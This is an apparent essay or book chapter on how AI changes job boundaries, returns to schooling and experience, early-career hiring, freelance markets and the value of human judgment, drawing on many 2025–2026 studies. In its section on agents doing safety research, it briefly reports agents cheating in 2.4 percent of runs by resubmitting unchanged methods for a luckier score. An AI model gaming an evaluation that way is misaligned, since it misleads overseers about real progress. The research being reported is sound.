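So far we have considered only removing tasks from an existing job, but employers also decide which tasks to combine into one. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models that decision. In the model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so an accountant who can settle a difficult tax question earns the same hourly wage while typing in receipts. Her employer could give the receipts to a lower-paid clerk, but then someone has to spend time reconstructing what the last person did and why. Employers set job boundaries by balancing the cost of paying expert wages for routine work against the cost of these handovers.

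Automation can split a job in two or widen it. A job tends to split when the machine has a standard interface, so that anyone can pick up its output. It tends to widen when running the machine takes knowledge of the case that only the jobholder has, unless the job is already at the top or bottom of the range of expertise. AI can also change the boundaries between jobs without automating anything, by making it easier to pick up somebody else's work.

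Demirer and colleagues give a numerical example of the same trade-off. A firm has three tasks that require 3, 1 and 2 units of skill and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. Handing over work after the first task adds 3 units of time, and handing it over after the second adds 0.5. Here pay depends on the sum of the skills in a job, so a job costs its total skill multiplied by its total time.

| How the firm divides the tasks | Cost if hand-offs are free | Cost with hand-offs |
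|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 9 | 18.5 |
| One worker for tasks 1 and 2, one for task 3 | 16 | 18 |
| One worker for task 1, one for tasks 2 and 3 | 15 | 24 |
| One generalist | 30 | 30 |

With hand-offs, the firm narrowly prefers someone who can do both of the first two tasks. If AI notes cut the cost of the first hand-off from 3 to 2.8, three specialists would be cheapest again, at 17.9. Two people's jobs would change a lot, but the firm would save only about half a percent. Gans finds more generally that small improvements in technology can noticeably change the content of jobs while saving employers very little. Extensive reorganisation therefore doesn't prove that productivity has risen much.

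His result for pay is less favorable to workers than the O-ring model's. If the market price of each level of expertise stays the same, pay changes only when the most expert task in a job changes. An accountant who no longer handles receipts but still answers tax questions earns the same hourly rate, whereas in the O-ring model she becomes more valuable because she has more time for those questions. Both results could hold if the extra time improves expert tax work enough to raise its market price, but losing the dull part of a job is not enough by itself to raise pay.

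Redrawing jobs can also change which skill an employer pays for. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a radiologist who classifies images and consults with other doctors, while a technical specialist handles quality assurance. If AI reads the images, the hospital might combine consulting with oversight of the AI system, which rewards breadth, or it might have a senior doctor consult and a specialist monitor the system. Either way, skill at reading images, once the main basis for the radiologist's pay, could matter much less.

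In Gans's model, a varied mix of tasks can protect an expert's job even when the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task disappears.

### The same job, different workers

Two people in the same job can be good at different parts of it. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, build a model around this. In one of their examples, a job divides its time between four tasks in shares of 20, 40, 10 and 30 percent. If AI takes the first task, the others grow to 50, 12.5 and 37.5 percent. The effect of this shift on a worker's pay, in logarithms, is

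share of time on the automated task × (average skill at the other tasks − skill at the automated task)

where the average gives more weight to tasks that take more time. A clerk who is 65 percent more productive at the first task than at the others would lose about 10 percent. A colleague with the opposite pattern would gain about 10 percent. The occupation's exposure score is the same for both of them.

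Freund and Mann can't observe these skills directly, so they infer them from the careers and wages of about 6,000 Americans in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979. They then suppose that AI automates part of each kind of task, in line with published exposure ratings. On average, workers in moderately exposed occupations gain because they can focus on what they do best, while those in highly exposed occupations lose because AI takes over the work they do best.

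Individual outcomes vary widely around the averages. In an earlier version of Freund and Mann's paper, office workers who chose their jobs because they were good at processing records lose when AI takes over that task. Those who chose the same jobs because they were good with customers or at coordinating people gain, as do people who switch into office work once it no longer requires skill with records. In the 2026 version, some of the losers are stuck because the other jobs that would suit them have changed in the same way.

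In the model, the return to social skills rises overall, the return to analytical skills falls, and low earners gain slightly more than high earners. The model also reproduces the past rise in the return to social skills, but its fit to average pay by occupation is only moderate, with a correlation of 0.49, and it doesn't account for workers learning new skills. The exposure ratings date from the early days of large language models. If AI can now do more of each job, some occupations that were rated moderately exposed, and so gain in the model, may already be losing instead.

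### When AI makes the expert part easy

Workers can keep a task and still lose the pay premium for it if AI makes the task easy enough for many more people to do. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) calls this simplification. It distinguishes simplification from automation, where AI does the task, and from augmentation, where AI makes everyone faster at it.

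The model scores skills and task requirements from 1 to 7. A worker one point short of a task's requirement is 4.3 percent less productive at it. The penalty grows with the square of the gap, so a worker three points short is about 33 percent less productive. If AI lowers the requirement by one point, the worker who was three points short becomes about 25 percent more productive, and the worker who was one point short becomes about 4.5 percent more productive. A worker who already met the requirement becomes no more productive and faces more competition.

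In their moderate scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent and the 90-10 wage ratio falls by 24 percent. This ratio is the pay of someone who earns more than 90 percent of workers divided by the pay of someone who earns more than only 10 percent. With a 24 percent drop, a ratio of 5 would become 3.8. The ratio falls by 13 percent in the slow scenario and 33 percent in the rapid one.

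Simplification accounts for nearly all of the fall in inequality, which would rise slightly without it. Augmentation adds 22 percent to average wages and automation adds 8 percent, while simplification takes away 3 percent because people learn less from easier work. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls most, as happened to stock clerks when computers arrived.

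These numbers depend on many assumptions. In the moderate scenario, AI saves 25 percent of workers' time on average, can do 22 percent of tasks on its own, and most often lowers a skill requirement by one point. Althoff and Reichardt got these figures by asking language models, including GPT-4o, though they checked the answers against expert ratings and experiments. They assume that AI does automated tasks 27 percent more cheaply than people, and they compare the economy before AI with one that has fully adjusted to it.

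The assumption that everyone uses AI matters most. Less skilled workers have been slower to take it up. When Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adopting it, the 90-10 ratio still falls by 15 percent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent. The fall in inequality therefore looks fairly robust within their model, but the 28 percent raise does not.

Job adverts provide some evidence of simplification. Before 2022, the expertise required in adverts showed no unusual trend for occupations that AI should simplify, according to the model. Since then, required expertise in occupations one standard deviation higher on predicted simplification has fallen by about 0.4 standard deviations relative to other occupations. The timing fits the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but other things in the labour market also changed around then, and employers can ask for less expertise without paying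 less.

Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, give a reason to doubt that the equalizing will last. In their model, workers can do a task themselves or delegate it to a machine. As the machine improves, inequality in many cases falls and then rises. A mediocre machine mainly helps people who were worse than it at the task. Once the machine is better than nearly everyone, the strongest workers delegate too, and they may pull ahead on the remaining tasks. Althoff and Reichardt's rapid scenario shows no such reversal.

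The two big simulations also give different results for which skills hold their value. Althoff and Reichardt find that the returns to all five of their skill types fall, with verbal skill losing most and manual and mathematical skill least. Degrees that rely on verbal and social skill, such as law and political science, lose value relative to engineering. Freund and Mann find that social skill gains value and analytical skill loses it. Part of the conflict may come from labels, since much of what Freund and Mann count as analytical is work with records and documents, whereas Althoff and Reichardt measure mathematics with a test. But the models also differ in whether AI makes dealing with people easier. In Freund and Mann's model, AI takes over paperwork and leaves workers more time to deal with people, but doesn't make that work any easier. In Althoff and Reichardt's, AI also helps poor negotiators,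 so being a good one is worth less. In both models, skilled manual work holds up comparatively well.

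## What do wages and hiring show so far?

The simulations disagree about which skills AI will make more valuable, but economists now have more than three years of wage data since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses these data to estimate what American employers pay for schooling and experience. In the occupations most exposed to AI, an extra year of schooling raises pay by less than it used to. An extra year of experience raises pay by more early in a career and by less late in one.

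These changes in pay are small so far. Changes in who gets hired look larger, but economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to them.

### What a year of schooling is worth

Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat schooling as a rough proxy for codified knowledge. In their model, AI adds the same amount of codified knowledge to what each worker already has. If a worker has 10 units from schooling, one more unit increases her stock by 10 percent. Once AI gives everyone another 10 units, one more unit of her own increases her total by only 5 percent. She may well produce more than before, but extra schooling gives her less of an advantage over other workers.

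To test this, they used hourly pay from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, from 2018 to June 2026. They ranked occupations with a 2021 index of how much the abilities a job requires overlap with what AI can do. Then they compared the top quarter, which includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers, with the bottom quarter, which includes truck drivers, construction labourers and waiters.

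The study measures the extra pay that another year of schooling brings within an occupation, so a general rise or fall in lawyers' pay doesn't affect the result. It uses difference-in-differences, which takes the change in that extra pay in exposed occupations after November 2022 and subtracts the change in unexposed ones, to remove anything that affected both.

The paper reports pay differences in log points, which are hundredths of a natural logarithm. Small differences in log points are almost the same as percentages, and log points can be added together. Before ChatGPT, a year of schooling was worth 7.5 log points in exposed occupations and 1.7 in unexposed ones. Afterwards, it was worth about 6.9 in exposed occupations and still 1.7 in the others. The estimated fall relative to unexposed occupations is 0.55 log points, or about 7 percent of the original premium. In an exposed occupation,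 someone with four more years of schooling than a similar colleague used to earn about 35 percent more and now earns about 32 percent more.

Several checks support the result. The return to schooling in exposed occupations showed no unusual trend before the release. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested a false shock date of January 2020, at the start of the pandemic, they found no effect. Leaving out computer and mathematical occupations, in case layoffs at technology firms were responsible, reduced the fall only to 0.49 log points.

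But this result depends heavily on how Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat the best-paid workers. The Census Bureau used to record all earnings above $2,884.61 a week as exactly that amount, and in April 2023 it began switching to an average for top earners. This affects 11.5 percent of workers in the exposed group and 0.7 percent in the unexposed group. Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume only that these people earn at least the threshold, and use a statistical model to estimate the rest. When they instead treated the Bureau's averages as actual earnings, the fall in the return to schooling shrank from 0.55 to 0.09 log points.

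Applying the old cap to every year gives a fall of 0.53. Levy Yeyati and colleagues have a good reason to reject that version, since it gives every top earner in a given month the same wage and so hides any effect of schooling among them. A 2026 working paper by Absawy used similar data but found a rising education premium. Levy Yeyati and colleagues say the treatment of top earners is one important difference between the two studies.

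In another, more worrying check, the paper compares the two least exposed quarters of occupations, where AI should have made little difference, and finds a fall in the return to schooling of about the same size. The paper discounts this result because that gap was already narrowing before ChatGPT, but it still shows that the return to schooling can drift this much for other reasons. The timing is also a little odd, because the largest drop (0.91 log points) came in the first twelve months, when most companies had barely started using AI.

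Exposed occupations, such as law, are also hard to compare with unexposed ones, such as waiting tables, because their workers differ in education. Average schooling ranges from 13 to 19 years across exposed occupations and from 10 to 14 across unexposed ones. If something other than AI made postgraduate degrees less valuable, lawyers' pay could fall relative to waiters', and the drop could look like an effect of AI.

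### What a year of experience is worth

Experience is the proxy for knowledge gained through practice. If such knowledge complements codified knowledge, it should gain value as AI makes codified knowledge easy to obtain. A social worker who can look up any rule in seconds has more use for a practised sense of which clients need closer attention. People learn fastest at the start of a career, so the gain should be largest in those years. Older workers also know many methods that AI makes obsolete, which lowers the value of their experience.

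The estimates follow this pattern. The last column below combines them with the paper's finding that pay for someone with sixteen years of schooling and fifteen of experience fell by 3.2 log points relative to a prediction based on unexposed occupations.

| Years of experience | Change in the return to one more year (log points) | Implied change in pay with sixteen years of schooling (log points) |
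|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.26 | −5.1 |
| 5 | +0.23 | −4.6 |
| 15 | about 0 | −3.2 |
| 25 | −0.12 | −3.5 |

The reward for an additional year of experience rose for workers with less than 18.1 years' experience and fell for those with more. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe this as a shift in favour of less experienced workers, but by these figures the least experienced graduates lost the most. A larger reward for moving from the third year to the fourth, for example, leaves someone in the third year further behind someone in the fourth. People with twenty-five years' experience still did better than beginners.

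The 18.1 years is a rough estimate. It assumes a simple curve for how pay rises with experience, and more flexible curves put the late-career decline somewhat later. That decline is also the least certain of the main results, because there are signs that it began before ChatGPT.

The early-career rise is stronger among people with a college credential, at 0.43 log points. The early-career rise is much weaker under an alternative exposure index, based on whether a language model could greatly reduce the time a task takes, though the return to schooling still falls by 0.42 log points. Experience is measured as years since leaving school, so a parent's five years at home count as work experience.

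### Fewer beginners

Employment has changed more than pay. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the 40 percent of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

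The gap came from hiring. Firms were not dismissing more young people from exposed jobs, and fewer people of all ages were leaving their jobs than before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on whether people hand a task over to Claude or work on it together. In occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, young workers' employment fell. Employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in an occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure. In occupations where people mostly work with Claude, employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster. Experienced workers also did better in occupations that rely on practice-based knowledge, even after controlling for education.

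The researchers are right not to claim that AI caused all of this. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and controlling for the share of graduates cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 percentage points to 9, and to a statistically insignificant 6 in a larger sample of firms. This control is appropriate if recent graduates fared worse because the pandemic left them less prepared. But if AI hurts young graduates by supplying what they learned at college, the control removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

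The pandemic also complicates the timing. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020, and their relative position for young workers has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points only reversed the boom, but the other 17 took that position below its 2018 and 2019 level, which is harder to explain as a return to normal.

The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large government survey, an estimate too imprecise to rule out zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and differ most in education, health and public administration. Following a fixed set of firms also misses beginners who now start at new or smaller companies.

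Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, provide more direct evidence on AI by comparing firms that adopted it with firms that did not. They used LinkedIn résumés and job adverts from about 281,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, as 10,433 had by March 2025. Junior employment at these firms followed the same trend as elsewhere until the end of 2022, then fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms within six quarters. Senior employment showed no break in trend. Slower hiring again explains most of the fall, and tasks that AI can do became less common in the adopters' adverts for junior jobs.

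Firms choose whether to adopt AI, which weakens this evidence. Adopters are much larger than other firms and could have had other reasons to stop hiring juniors in 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that neither differences between industries nor sensitivity to interest rates explained the decline. They were surprised by how early it started, and suggest that firms held back on hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If those firms were too optimistic about AI, some of the jobs may come back.

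AI's effects on workers look smaller in Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) matched survey responses about AI use from 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to government records of earnings and hours. Most employers had introduced chatbots, and many workers had taken on new tasks, such as overseeing AI. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also found no effect in early-career jobs.

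This is good evidence that chatbots had little effect on Danish employees up to December 2024. The records end then, so they can't show what effect AI agents had in 2026. Everyone in the survey also worked in an occupation exposed to AI, so if pay for a skill fell for both users and non-users, comparing the two groups would not reveal it.

Other results are mixed too. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI, but that firms using AI intensively employed about as many people overall as other firms. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that unemployment among recent American graduates did not rise in the summer of 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older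 graduates.

Most of these findings can be true together. Young people who can't get an exposed job often take another one. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent, so a large drop in some occupations needn't produce much unemployment. It seems fairly likely that American firms are hiring fewer beginners for exposed office jobs, but it's much less certain how much of this AI caused. Research by Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this in the payroll data.

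### Could selection explain the return to early experience?

Lower demand for beginners could explain both why early experience pays more and why firms hire fewer beginners. The return to early experience is the difference between a beginner's pay and the pay of somebody a few years ahead. If AI does the work beginners used to do, employers will hire fewer of them and offer them less, and that difference will grow.

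Levy Yeyati and colleagues also raise the possibility that different people now hold the jobs. But the most obvious kind of selection, in which employers hire only the stronger beginners, would narrow the pay gap between beginners and more experienced workers. Suppose half of beginners used to earn $24 an hour and half $30, while people with five more years of experience averaged $33. The average gap was $6. If employers now hire only the stronger half, the gap falls to $3 without anyone's pay changing. Pickier hiring would therefore hide a rise in the return to early experience, at least until those stronger beginners had worked for a few years.

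Selection could produce a false rise if exposed employers cut their best-paid beginner jobs, or if weaker workers left after a few years. There isn't much evidence for either. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell most among graduates of middling universities, and less among those from the most and least prestigious ones. Young workers are also leaving exposed jobs less often.

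The bigger problem is that the payroll data don't show the rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relationship between AI exposure and starting pay for young hires. Among people who stayed with the same employer, a group that avoids most of the selection problem, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, and not just for the young. If practice had become more valuable early in a career, young people in those jobs should have been getting unusually large raises.

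This isn't a decisive contradiction, because base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, and wages often take years to adjust. The payroll study also measures exposure with the alternative index, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues themselves found only a weak early-career rise using that index. But the evidence for a return to early experience so far comes from one survey and one way of ranking occupations, and it needs to be confirmed with data that follow the same workers over time.

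### Freelancers on Upwork

Freelance markets should react to AI faster than ordinary employment, because clients decide whom to hire for each new job. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for short contracts. Their data cover 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026.

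Researchers predicted how many contracts a freelancer would get each quarter from her self-description, education, work history, reputation on the freelancing site, and hourly rate. They calculated how much each kind of information raised or lowered the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of everything except the hourly rate fell by 7.8 percent in translation, the category most exposed to AI, relative to a category with no exposure, while the contribution of the hourly rate rose by 1.1 percent.

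The 7.8 percent figure may reflect lower demand for translators, so it doesn't show that clients now care less about how good a translator is. Contracts in the most exposed category fell by about 7 percent, and because the four contributions have to add up to the predicted number of contracts, most of that fall had to appear in them. The model also covers every kind of freelancer together, so a profile that describes a translator will predict fewer contracts if clients need fewer translators, even if those clients are just as selective as before.

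Siddiq and Zhang also split freelancers into stronger and weaker halves, based on the demand their profiles predicted before ChatGPT. In the most exposed category, the stronger half's contracts fell by about 6 percent relative to the weaker half's, beyond any relative change in unexposed categories. In the year to March 2026, the relative fall was about 10 percent. On the same kind of comparison, work also shifted towards cheaper freelancers by about 8 percent that year, but the estimate for the whole period was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

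Siddiq and Zhang had most profile details and hourly rates only as of March 2026, and their data omit freelancers who had closed their accounts by then. They also counted contracts rather than earnings, so someone who replaced ten small jobs with two large ones would appear to have lost work. Such shifts probably don't explain the whole decline, because earlier research by Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers' earnings also fell, with larger effects for top workers.

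These results mostly don't contradict the idea that AI raises the price of expertise, because Upwork's clients are often buying a task that AI can do itself. If AI produces a decent translation, the difference between a good translator and an average one matters less, which is the simplification that Althoff and Reichardt describe.

Experiments show the same narrowing when everyone does one task. Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* discusses a trial with management consultants in which AI improved the work of initially weaker performers by about 43 percent and that of the stronger half by 17 percent. But junior and senior workers usually do different tasks. A junior lawyer drafts memos, while a partner looks after clients and decides on strategy. If AI made all junior lawyers about equally good at memos, firms could hire fewer of them, while the partner's experience could become more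 valuable. Employees can also shift their time to the parts of their jobs that AI doesn't do, which is harder for freelancers who sell one task at a time.

A long record of good reviews is closer to practice-based knowledge than a degree is, yet the contribution of reputation fell about as much as that of education and work history. This is only weak evidence against the claim that experience gains value, because past contracts also reveal what kind of work a freelancer does. The finding fits better with the narrower claim that experience gains value when it is in something AI can't yet do.

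### Adverts for AI skills

People often name "AI skills" as the skills gaining value. The consultancy PwC and others compare pay in job adverts that ask for AI skills with pay in adverts that don't. Such comparisons can show that jobs that ask for AI skills pay more, but not that learning to use AI would raise a given person's pay.

Firms that advertise AI roles tend to be larger, and large firms tend to pay more anyway. Those that Hosseini and Lichtinger identified made up under 4 percent of firms but about 16 percent of employment. The people who get these jobs may also have earned more wherever they worked. "AI skills" can mean anything from designing models to using a chatbot, so a premium for a few specialists is weak evidence of what an accountant would gain from a short course. Adverts also record the pay employers offer, not what they end up paying, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues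 cite evidence that AI leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

Even if the wage premium for AI skills is real, it may not last. Earlier kinds of new work lost their premium as more people learned to do them, and AI is getting easier to use.

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study is closer to the right test because it follows the earnings of people who took up AI. The study found that these workers were moving into better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful, but by the end of 2024 too few had moved for this to raise average earnings.

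## Which kinds of judgment become more valuable?

If skill at using AI doesn't stay scarce for long, people usually recommend judgment next. The advice is hard to follow because the word covers so many abilities. A doctor's judgment might mean sensing that a patient is sicker than his chart suggests, or deciding with him how much discomfort a few more months of life are worth. AI could become better than the doctor at recognizing how sick the patient is and still be no help with that decision.

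### Prediction and judgment

*Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) divides decisions into prediction, which assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, and judgment, which assigns values to them.

Suppose a sensor estimates a 2 percent chance that a tray of cream cakes left in a warm kitchen has spoiled. The baker can earn $300 by selling them. Whether she should depends on how bad she thinks poisoning her customers would be, which the sensor can't measure. If she thinks it would be as bad as losing $10,000, the expected harm is $200 and she should sell. At $50,000, the expected harm is $1,000 and she should throw the cakes away.

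But a better sensor might make her judgment less important. If the sensor were never wrong, she would sell the good cakes and bin the bad ones whatever figure she had in mind. So cheaper prediction doesn't necessarily make judgment more valuable.

Much of what people call judgment is prediction. Deming's experienced salesperson predicts which pitch will persuade a buyer, and an accountant who senses that a client's figures are off is also predicting.

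### Seeing what to improve, doing it and using the result

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), by the same three economists, splits judgment further into two kinds. Its model follows someone who improves a piece of work in rounds, such as a designer refining a product. In each round, she needs opportunity judgment to notice something worth improving, implementation skill to carry out the improvement, and payoff judgment to know what to do with the result. The work ends when she sees nothing more to improve.

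With some simplifying assumptions, the value she produces is

V = Γ × (α²Δ²s/4 + θ/s)

where Γ is the number of improvements she can expect to find, s is her implementation skill, θ is the quality of the tool, Δ is what a successful improvement is worth, and α is the chance that she can make use of a success. The last term, θ/s, is what the tool adds. It is larger for less skilled people because the tool does a fixed amount of work, and that work would have cost them more effort. Γ multiplies everything, so a person who sees more opportunities gets more out of any tool.

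The formula holds only while the person still does some of the implementing, but a simple example can show what happens after that. Suppose a successful improvement is worth $160. Without a tool, strong implementers always succeed, with $80 worth of effort. Weak implementers do best by putting in $40 worth of effort for a 50 percent chance of success. People with a good eye find 1.5 improvements on average, and people with an ordinary eye find one. A modest tool succeeds half the time on its own, and a perfect tool always succeeds.

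| Worker | No tool | Modest tool | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong implementer, good eye | $120 | $150 | $240 |
| Strong implementer, ordinary eye | $80 | $100 | $160 |
| Weak implementer, good eye | $60 | $120 | $240 |
| Weak implementer, ordinary eye | $40 | $80 | $160 |

Without a tool, it is better to be a strong implementer with an ordinary eye than a weak implementer with a good eye. With the modest tool, that is no longer true. With the perfect tool, implementation skill is worth nothing, and a good eye is worth $80 to everyone, up from $20 or $40.

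The gap between the best and worst worker narrows from $80 to $70 and then widens back to $80. Agrawal and colleagues predict this U shape if people differ a lot in implementation skill and less in opportunity judgment. They suggest that the many studies in which AI narrowed differences between workers may have captured only the first half of the U. However, the ratio of the best worker's output to the worst's in the table falls from 3 without a tool to 1.5 with the perfect one, so whether inequality ends up rising depends on whether you measure it in dollars or ratios.

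Payoff judgment, by contrast, gains value in the model only if a better tool makes success more likely. Knowing which treatment fits a disease, for example, is worth more to a doctor whose diagnoses are more often right. But a better tool may not make success more likely, because people put in less effort when they have help. The strong implementers in the table succeed every time with or without a tool and just work less when they have one, so their payoff judgment is worth no more than before. For weak implementers, the perfect tool raises the chance of success from 50 to 100 percent, which doubles the value of being slightly better at using a success. Payoff judgment should therefore gain most when AI does work that people previously did badly.

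### What happened to strong and weak performers

If the model is right, AI should help weak performers most in work that is mostly implementation, and strong performers most in work that depends on judgment. Agrawal and colleagues contrast two experiments that fit this prediction. In a call centre, AI suggestions raised the number of problems staff resolved per hour by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent for novices and low-skilled workers, but had little effect on the most experienced. In a university debate competition, access to generative AI made stronger debaters 12 percent more likely to win but had little effect on weaker debaters' chances.

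According to the debate judges' scores, AI helped weaker debaters make clearer arguments and helped stronger ones with credibility, rhetoric and rebuttal. Agrawal and colleagues treat clarity as implementation and the other three as judgment. This seems reasonable, but they chose the categories after seeing the results, and someone else might call rhetoric an implementation skill.

Otis and co-authors ran a trial that gave small firms in Kenya business advice from AI. The lowest-performing firms got no benefit. One explanation is that advice only helps owners who can tell which of it to follow. But struggling firms may also lack the money or customers to act on good advice, in which case better judgment wouldn't have helped them much.

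The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from Dell'Acqua and co-authors' trial with management consultants, in which weaker performers improved most. It means that AI can be good at one task and bad at another that looks equally difficult. The trial also included a task designed to be beyond the AI, and consultants who used AI did worse on it than those who didn't. Knowing where the frontier lies is valuable, but that knowledge goes out of date quickly because each new model moves the frontier.

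The best evidence for opportunity judgment comes from an older technology. Research by Teodoridis, which Agrawal and colleagues discuss, found that when Microsoft's Kinect sensor made machine vision cheap, specialists in machine vision published less, while generalists who could spot new uses for it gained more. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* originally cited a paper on AI and scientific discovery, but its editors removed the references after MIT said it had no confidence in the research, so that paper should not count as evidence.

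### Agents that do safety research

The AI in these trials mostly gave advice or drafted text. Agents can now carry out a whole piece of research, which is closer to the last column of the table. AI safety research helps show what work remains for people, because several groups there have tested judgment separately from the ability to write code and run experiments.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents train small models to stop misbehaving in ten specific ways, such as telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, checked the score and tried again. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience spent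 up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures.

The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get there. At the paper's rates, the model use for that time costs about $130, excluding graphics processors, while eight hours of one researcher's time costs up to $1,200.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The human researchers had to submit a method without seeing its score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

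In a second test, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't help. This suggests that a quick idea from an experienced researcher added little to the published research both sets of agents had read. It doesn't mean the agents could have managed without that earlier human work.

People had still decided which failures mattered, chosen the tests and set the rules. The rules were necessary because the agents cheated in 2.4 percent of runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues see the results as evidence for a division of labour in which people build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

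Deciding which research is worth doing is harder to test because nobody can score it automatically. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experts' opinions instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Models then had to pick which of two proposals the researchers preferred. Over 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. The margin of error was about ten points, so Fable 5 may have done no better than chance, which is 50 percent. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were among the best on general tests of agents.

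Several things make this apparent human advantage less impressive. The 77 percent applies only to easy cases, since Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and whose raters felt strongly confident. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on pairs that addressed different research questions, which is arguably closer to the choice someone with a budget faces. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the human raters spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion.

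More fundamentally, the test measures agreement with experts. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. If safety researchers share a mistaken preference, a model with better taste would score lower for disagreeing with them.

### Is AI acquiring judgment too?

The argument for human judgment in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* assumes that AI has little judgment of its own, and that this judgment is fixed before the system starts, so it can't adapt to the case in front of it. Small disadvantages add up. A person who spots the next improvement 60 percent of the time finds 1.5 improvements on average, while a machine that spots it 54 percent of the time finds about 1.17, or 22 percent fewer. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better tools may make full automation less attractive, because each opportunity the machine misses is worth more.

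That assumption was more reasonable in 2025 than it is now. An agent that reads its results and changes its approach is adapting its judgment as it works. If it learns to spot improvements as often as a person does, the argument does not support keeping the person.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that this is happening. It tested models on eight machine-learning research problems. The model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system did all the coding, so programming skill couldn't explain the outcome. Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same coder, and the best expert attempt at each problem served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123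 for the experts' runs. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models on this test has doubled about every three months.

Most people would call this judgment, and it's hard to reconcile with the claim that AI only implements. However, the problems came ready-made, with a clear score that usually took less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the human experts used for comparison could still see their scores. The best experts were also better at recognising when an apparent improvement was just noise.

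Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. They found none in the human experts' submissions either, so this is no evidence that humans are better at inventing.

*TastyBench* distinguishes between choosing a research problem and choosing a method. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the choice of method. Models look weaker at choosing problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with what human researchers in the same fields chose to work on, and found that the models' choices fell well short. A proposal can be good without matching what humans chose, but experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI also rated the AI ones lower, especially on their chance of success. They gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared, so the models don't seem to have found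 good opportunities that people had overlooked. *SoundnessBench* (2026) found that models are persistently too optimistic about whether a proposed method is sound.

So far, AI's judgment seems to be best where it can try something and quickly find out how well it worked. This limit is probably temporary. People can turn more kinds of work into problems with a score, and experts already sell their judgments as training data.

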